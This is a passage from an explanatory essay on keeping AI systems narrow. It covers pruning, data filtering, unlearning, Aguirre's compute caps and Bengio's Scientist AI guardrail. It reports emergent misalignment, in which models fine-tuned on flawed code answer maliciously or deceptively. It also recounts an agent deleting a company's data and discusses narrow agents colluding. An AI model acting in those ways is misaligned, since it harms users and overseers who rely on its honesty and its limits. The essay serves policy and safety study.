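How much this matters depends partly on where the danger comes from. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. If they are right, restricting a general model to narrow uses could provide much of the safety of a narrow system. But restrictions on customers' products would not prevent the harm a general model could do if criminals stole it, or if its developer gave it too much freedom inside the company.

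Firms also face pressure to give general models more autonomy after installing them. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied stopped for a person within ten steps because they were unreliable, not because their owners wanted the interruptions. As reliability improves, the owners will have the reason Gwern described in 2016 for removing the person, and this time the system left to run alone will be broadly capable.

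## Attempts since 2023 to keep AI narrow by training or by rule

Customers often have good reasons to choose a general model, so price alone is unlikely to persuade them to use narrow AI. Since 2023, researchers have looked for ways to train capable systems that lack broad abilities, or to remove abilities from general models. Others have proposed rules that would make narrow systems the cheaper choice for companies, or sometimes the only legal one.

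### Learning a skill from narrow data

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether a neural network can learn a difficult skill without learning other things first. They used an artificial puzzle to control which skills depended on which.

Each example in the puzzle is a string of 68 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The first four bits are switches, and each switch has its own set of four bits among the other 64. The network has to learn which bits these are. If one switch is on, the network must report whether that switch's four bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. If all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 bits together.

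The 16-bit task is very hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the right bits still does no better than chance, so nothing in its training indicates that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four small tasks can solve the 16-bit task by combining their answers.

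Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four small tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the combined task, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Networks with one hidden layer did worse on the mixture than networks with two, which fits the idea that the first layer solves the small tasks and the second combines the answers.

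The result may help explain why the best system for a particular job is often a general model, but it doesn't show that a narrow system needs unrelated knowledge. All four small tasks were parts of the final job, so a developer who knew about them could include them in training and still get a network that solves only one family of puzzles. Nobody has a complete list of the component skills for a real job, and broad training is a way to include them without knowing what they are.

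Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the effect is on real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a huge collection of text, and Waymo's early driverless service supports this.

### Cutting a general model down

Developers can also prune a general model, which means deleting the parts that a job doesn't need. They usually score each neuron by how much removing it changes the model's error on the chosen task, then delete the neurons with the lowest scores.

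Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated groups of puzzles, then pruned them to keep only the skill for one group. In many of the networks, a little more training brought back part of the skill they had tried to remove, because the two skills shared neurons.

They had more success when they first trained the network on the wanted puzzles with an added penalty:

penalty = *λ* × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

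The sum runs over all neurons, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. Shrinking a small neuron reduces the penalty as much as shrinking a large one by the same amount, so training pushes neurons that contribute little to zero. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They then tried pruning on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, aiming to preserve its ability to predict Python code. Deleting neurons quickly damaged the model, but a little further training on Python repaired it. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger model. This comparison doesn't count the training of the original general model.

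After a moderate amount of repair training, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a separate "Python" part that a developer can keep while discarding the rest. The researchers' scoring method was simple, though, and a better one might find such a part.

The researchers did not test what else the pruned language models could do. The smaller model was good at Python, but it may still have been able to answer many questions about history or chemistry. So far, there is better evidence that pruning saves money than that it makes a general model safe.

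Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills or gets its abilities from one general method of reasoning. If the skills are separate, developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want, but if they depend on one general method, a narrow version may never be as good.

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes language models trained for a single field, such as structural engineering. The paper presents their inability to handle other subjects as a safety feature, because it reduces the risk of confident wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. The risk falls only if the model can detect that a question is unfamiliar, which MYCIN could not do in the cholera example.

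### Removing a dangerous subject

A less ambitious approach is to leave a model general but without knowledge of one dangerous subject. Developers can filter the subject out of the training data, or they can use unlearning, which trains the model to lose the knowledge afterwards.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases, which keeps the rest of a useful document, such as a history article with one paragraph on smallpox.

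In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering words and phrases out of the training data reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut of only about 30 times. The model trained with word and phrase filtering scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are likely to be large.

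However, anyone with a copy of the model can train it on the missing subject. *DETER* (2026) measured how much training this takes, again using medical knowledge, in models of up to about a billion parameters. At the largest size, a filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Extra training to suppress medical knowledge raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the amount in the model's original training.

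*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports much greater resistance to retraining. Its models were trained on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon, and they withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens. The filtering did not affect their general abilities. The two results are not directly comparable, because one measures how well a model predicts medical text and the other tests for knowledge related to biological threats. A model may quickly learn the style of a subject without learning its harder facts.

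In some subjects, harmful knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need to know much of the same material. The paper leaves open whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from data that looks harmless.

Unlearning has generally been easier to undo than filtering. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best methods designed to resist retraining withstand only several hundred steps of it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps.

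*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to make hazardous knowledge easier to remove by first moving it to a known part of the model. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers trained the models to process hazardous subjects in particular experts, then deleted those experts. The deletion reduced one model's score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%. General ability fell only slightly.

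Deleting other parts of the same size did not remove the knowledge, whereas in the Python experiment random pruning worked about as well as targeted pruning. This suggests that developers can't count on finding a skill in one place but can sometimes train a model to store it in one place. A company could then release the reduced model to the public and give the full one to trusted laboratories.

None of these methods makes a model narrow. A model with no knowledge of dangerous biology can still write software, give legal advice and run as an agent. Filtering and unlearning limit what criminals can do with a model, but they do little to reduce the risk of losing control of a capable general agent.

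Narrow models can need filtering too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Neither model can hold a conversation, but either might help somebody design a pathogen. Later training on the missing genomes can restore some of Evo 2's dangerous abilities.

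### Narrow training with broad effects

Most companies that want a specialised model take a general one and train it further on their own task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. They trained language models on examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a computer security class.

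Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it occurs across model families and sizes, even when the extra training makes only a very small adjustment to the model. The cause is still disputed. The training may strengthen a malicious character the model had already learned to imitate. The model may also infer a bad intention from the examples, or the explanation may lie in the training process itself.

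The effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work arguing that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task.

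These studies show that narrow training can change how a model uses its broad abilities, and a developer who tests only the intended task could miss the change. The studies used harmful training data, so they don't show that training a model to sort insurance claims will make it malicious. A chess engine has no broad abilities to change, so training it on bad moves would just make it play bad chess. A company gives up this safety advantage when it builds its specialist from a general model.

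### Aguirre's limits on combined abilities

The most detailed proposal for rules comes from Aguirre, who wants the strictest treatment for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. His plan has four main parts:

1. Developers would report the computing used by any model above 10²⁵ operations in training or 10¹⁸ operations per second in use.
2. Governments would ban models above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use. In March 2025, no developer had yet trained a model that large.
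3. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove that they were careless. In cases of gross negligence, executives could be personally liable.
4. Regulators would license systems according to how many of the properties they have.

| Properties at a high level | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
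| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Computing above either cap | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Robotaxis would probably be in the two-property row but would keep their existing regulation and ordinary liability. Today's best coding agents would probably be in or near the three-property row.

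Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is narrow, weak or passive. He defines a narrow system as one that its developers designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. Narrow here mostly means limited in capability, so a customer-service product built on a general model would have trouble qualifying, whatever its instructions.

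The plan allows general systems as well as narrow ones. A very capable general model could qualify as passive if it only answers questions. But the model must remain passive even after modest changes, and developers have turned chatbots into agents mainly by giving them tools and a loop that keeps them running. Aguirre accepts that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

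Enforcement would rely on hardware because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. A chip could hold a secret key that proves its identity, refuse to connect to unapproved chips, and stop working unless it regularly receives permission. A regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the regulator.

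Better algorithms would gradually weaken the caps. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same were true of general models, developers could match a 10²⁷-operation model with about 10²⁵ operations after five years. The cap would have to fall a hundredfold to have the same effect, and it would then cover far more companies.

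Under Aguirre's accounting, the total for a small distilled model includes the computing that went into its larger teacher. A company therefore could not get round the cap by training an illegal model and selling only a small copy. Regulators would need reliable records of each model's origins, since the small model's size would not reveal them.

### Narrow agents with restricted actions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions a system can take). They argue that a dangerous agent needs all three, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control.

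Developers limit a narrow agent's intelligence by training it on data for one task or distilling it from a general model. They can then restrict its actions to the same task. For example, a driving system would control only a car, and a laboratory system only its own equipment. The proposal combines these two limits, which gives people some protection if either one fails.

Restricting actions is worthwhile even for a general agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an incident in July 2025 in which an AI agent at a software company deleted a huge amount of data. An agent without permission to delete data could not have done that, however badly it misunderstood its instructions.

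Bengio and colleagues put more of their effort into another system, called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. One of its uses would be to check an agent's proposed actions. It would consider every plausible theory of what might happen and weight each by how likely it is to be true:

chance of harm = Σ (chance of harm if the theory is true × probability of the theory)

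Suppose a laboratory robot is about to mix two chemicals. One theory, which has a 90% probability of being correct, gives a 0.1% chance of an explosion, and another, which has a 10% probability, gives a 50% chance. The overall risk is about 5%, so a check with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, so Scientist AI would not be as simple as a chemical plant's safety layer. It would also need broad knowledge to foresee harm outside the agent's own field. A society that relied on it would have narrow agents but would still have built powerful general AI.

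People could also turn Scientist AI, like Karnofsky's tool AI, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous requests.

### A preference for narrow tools in policing

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a more practical case for narrow AI. They argue that building a narrow tool produces much of the evidence needed to judge its safety. Developers of a face-matching system have to define a correct match, collect labelled examples and measure errors. They can then compare error rates between ethnic groups.

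A police force that uses a general model to summarise case files can skip all of this. People have not agreed on how to measure whether a summary is correct, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and similar behaviour by another group as "distressed", and a count of errors would miss the difference.

Many police policies rely on a person to check the model's work. Relins and Birks object that an officer can find an important omission in a summary only by reading the original file, which takes up most of the time saved. Their objection is strongest for summaries and analysis. Checking is easier when the output is short and the evidence is close at hand, as with a date copied from a form.

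They recommend that police forces use a narrow tool wherever one is practical, but admit that "in many cases" none will be available because the data doesn't exist, the task is too new or development costs too much. They say forces should pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed ways to test them for particular police tasks. Until then, many of these tasks would stay manual.

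Relins and Birks would classify a product by the model it runs on, however it is packaged. If a general model performs any step in a process, they would treat the whole process as general. Under this rule, a product counts as narrow only if its models have limited capabilities, even if it is used for a single task.

The rule is sensible for written analysis but probably too strict for jobs with a few fixed outputs, such as the insurer's 12 claim labels, where testers can measure errors directly. Narrow tools also need testing, and Relins and Birks acknowledge that some narrow AI systems in criminal justice have been unsafe.

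### Safety as a property of the whole system

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and organisations cause accidents together. He argues that nobody can judge an AI model safe in isolation, because its safety depends on where and how people use it.

The reliability of a part doesn't determine whether the whole system is safe. MCAS followed its programming when it pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, but the aircraft was unsafe. Dobbe gives an example of the reverse: weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong but rarely cause accidents, because pilots have live measurements and training for sudden changes.

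He sees general-purpose AI as an extreme case of what engineers call the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit how complicated a bridge can become, but software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. When something goes wrong, competition and tight budgets encourage them to patch the system instead of redesigning it. Knight Capital's forgotten trading code shows that narrow software can have the same problem.

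For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse as part of the whole system. This mainly limits the system's use and operating domain, and reduces complexity as well. His argument also suggests that narrow design is not enough, because if safety depends on the whole system, a narrow model still needs suitable sensors, trained staff and a safe way to fail.

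### Defining generality in law

Rules that treat general and narrow AI differently need a legal test to distinguish the two. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks are required or how to decide whether two tasks are distinct.

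The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rough test, under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A common estimate shows how these numbers relate to real models:

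training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 1 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations to train. That is below the first threshold, but the model could still hold a simple conversation and write short programs. A speech-recognition model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train is above the threshold and produces language, but it only transcribes speech. The guidelines make an exception for models like this, so officials still have to judge how general a model is.

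The amount of computing used to train a model doesn't show how many things the model can do. A company could use 10²⁵ operations to train a program that only plays chess. The figure is more useful for finding models that might be dangerous, and Aguirre describes it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers can report it before a model is finished, when nobody can yet test the model's range of abilities.

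Testing abilities directly would come closer to what the law is meant to measure, but regulators would need to agree on which tasks to include. Experts already disagree about whether AlphaFold is narrow, and a developer might hide or overlook abilities that the tests do not cover. A workable law would probably use the amount of computing to select models for scrutiny, then rely on tests and expert judgement. Companies would have less certainty than under a single number, and more opportunities to dispute decisions.

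### Who pays, and what happens to competitors

| Approach | What it limits | Who bears the cost | Answer to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training and pruning | Capability, if the unwanted skills really go | Developers, who need data and engineering for each job | Small models are cheaper to run |
| Filtering and unlearning | One subject in a general model | Developers, and legitimate users of that subject | Other abilities suffer little |
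| Aguirre | Capability, autonomy and total computing | Developers of the most powerful models, and people who would have gained from faster progress | Common caps, chip controls and an international agreement |
| Bengio and colleagues | Capability and permitted actions | Developers, and users who want more flexible agents | Laws and treaties |
| Relins and Birks | Capability, judged by the underlying model | Police forces, and the public if services are slower | A pause for all police forces |
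| Dobbe | Use, operating domain and complexity | Organisations that have to redesign their systems | Safety rules and standards |

Filtering is the easiest method to adopt, and much easier than narrow training, because a company can use it and still sell a general model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for avoiding hazardous abilities are not always competitive in practice. It also notes that many everyday requests do not need the most intelligent model, so companies have some room to use weaker systems without losing customers.

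Police forces do not compete for customers, so a pause is easier for them than for software companies. They still face pressure to save money. Relins and Birks cite a British government review that puts the potential savings from fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion a year. Individual officers are also adopting general models on their own, which would be hard to detect during a national pause. A pause would be easier to introduce before forces have reorganised their work around these tools.

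Aguirre gives the fullest answer to the problem of competition between companies and countries. Strict liability acts like the cost of proving safety in the earlier model, making a general agent more expensive without changing the cost of a narrow system. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, its developer would pay an average of $10 million a year, which some developers would readily accept. Liability is also weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Aguirre therefore wants regulation to replace liability as the main protection.

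Internationally, he proposes that the United States first pause training above the cap and ask other countries to do the same. It could lift the pause if they refused. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency to monitor computing. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips.

This plan accounts for the risk that a country acting alone might fall behind, but it depends on governments deciding that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. The chip controls could help governments verify an agreement they already want, but do much less to make them want one, especially in a country that expects to make its own chips.

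### Combining narrow systems

Another objection is that people could connect many narrow systems into a broad one, as comprehensive AI services would do deliberately. Each system might pass a safety test even if the combination could do something that none of them could do alone.

Suppose one program designs proteins, another plans laboratory procedures and a third operates a laboratory robot. The first can't make the proteins it designs, and the other two can't design proteins, but together the three might produce a toxin. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) studies this problem with a mathematical structure that records which combinations of abilities make another ability possible. Its method compares a proposed combination with a list calculated in advance, so the check itself is fast.

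Preparing that list is the hard part, because 100 systems can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The check can only find dangers that follow from the rules somebody has entered, and the most worrying combinations may be ones nobody has considered.

Something also has to coordinate the systems. A general model is very good at this because it can read instructions for unfamiliar software and recover from some errors. Without general models, a person or a conventional program would have to coordinate them, which would be slower and much harder to scale. The objection is therefore strongest when narrow tools and general models are both available, as they are now. A complete ban on general models would weaken the objection, although a skilled group of criminals could still connect the tools themselves.

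Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter by Aguirre, supports combining AI with ordinary software in systems where no single part comes close to AGI and people can follow how the parts work together. Such a system could be both very general and very capable. Its safety would then depend on people staying in control, and its owner would have the usual commercial reasons to take that control away from them.

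Aguirre's accounting covers combinations in principle, because it counts the computing behind every model that contributes to a result. But specialised models can be very small. By his figures, AlphaFold took about a 100,000th as much computing to train as GPT-4, so 1,000 such systems would together take about 1% as much as GPT-4. A group of dangerous narrow tools could easily stay below his caps, and regulators would then have to rely on licensing and liability.

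Bengio and colleagues add that narrow agents might collude. Preventing them from communicating would make collusion harder, but many useful agents have to exchange information, and they can also affect each other through a shared market or road. Regulators would therefore need to examine the connections between systems as well as the systems themselves, and those connections can change quickly, even long after each system has passed its tests.
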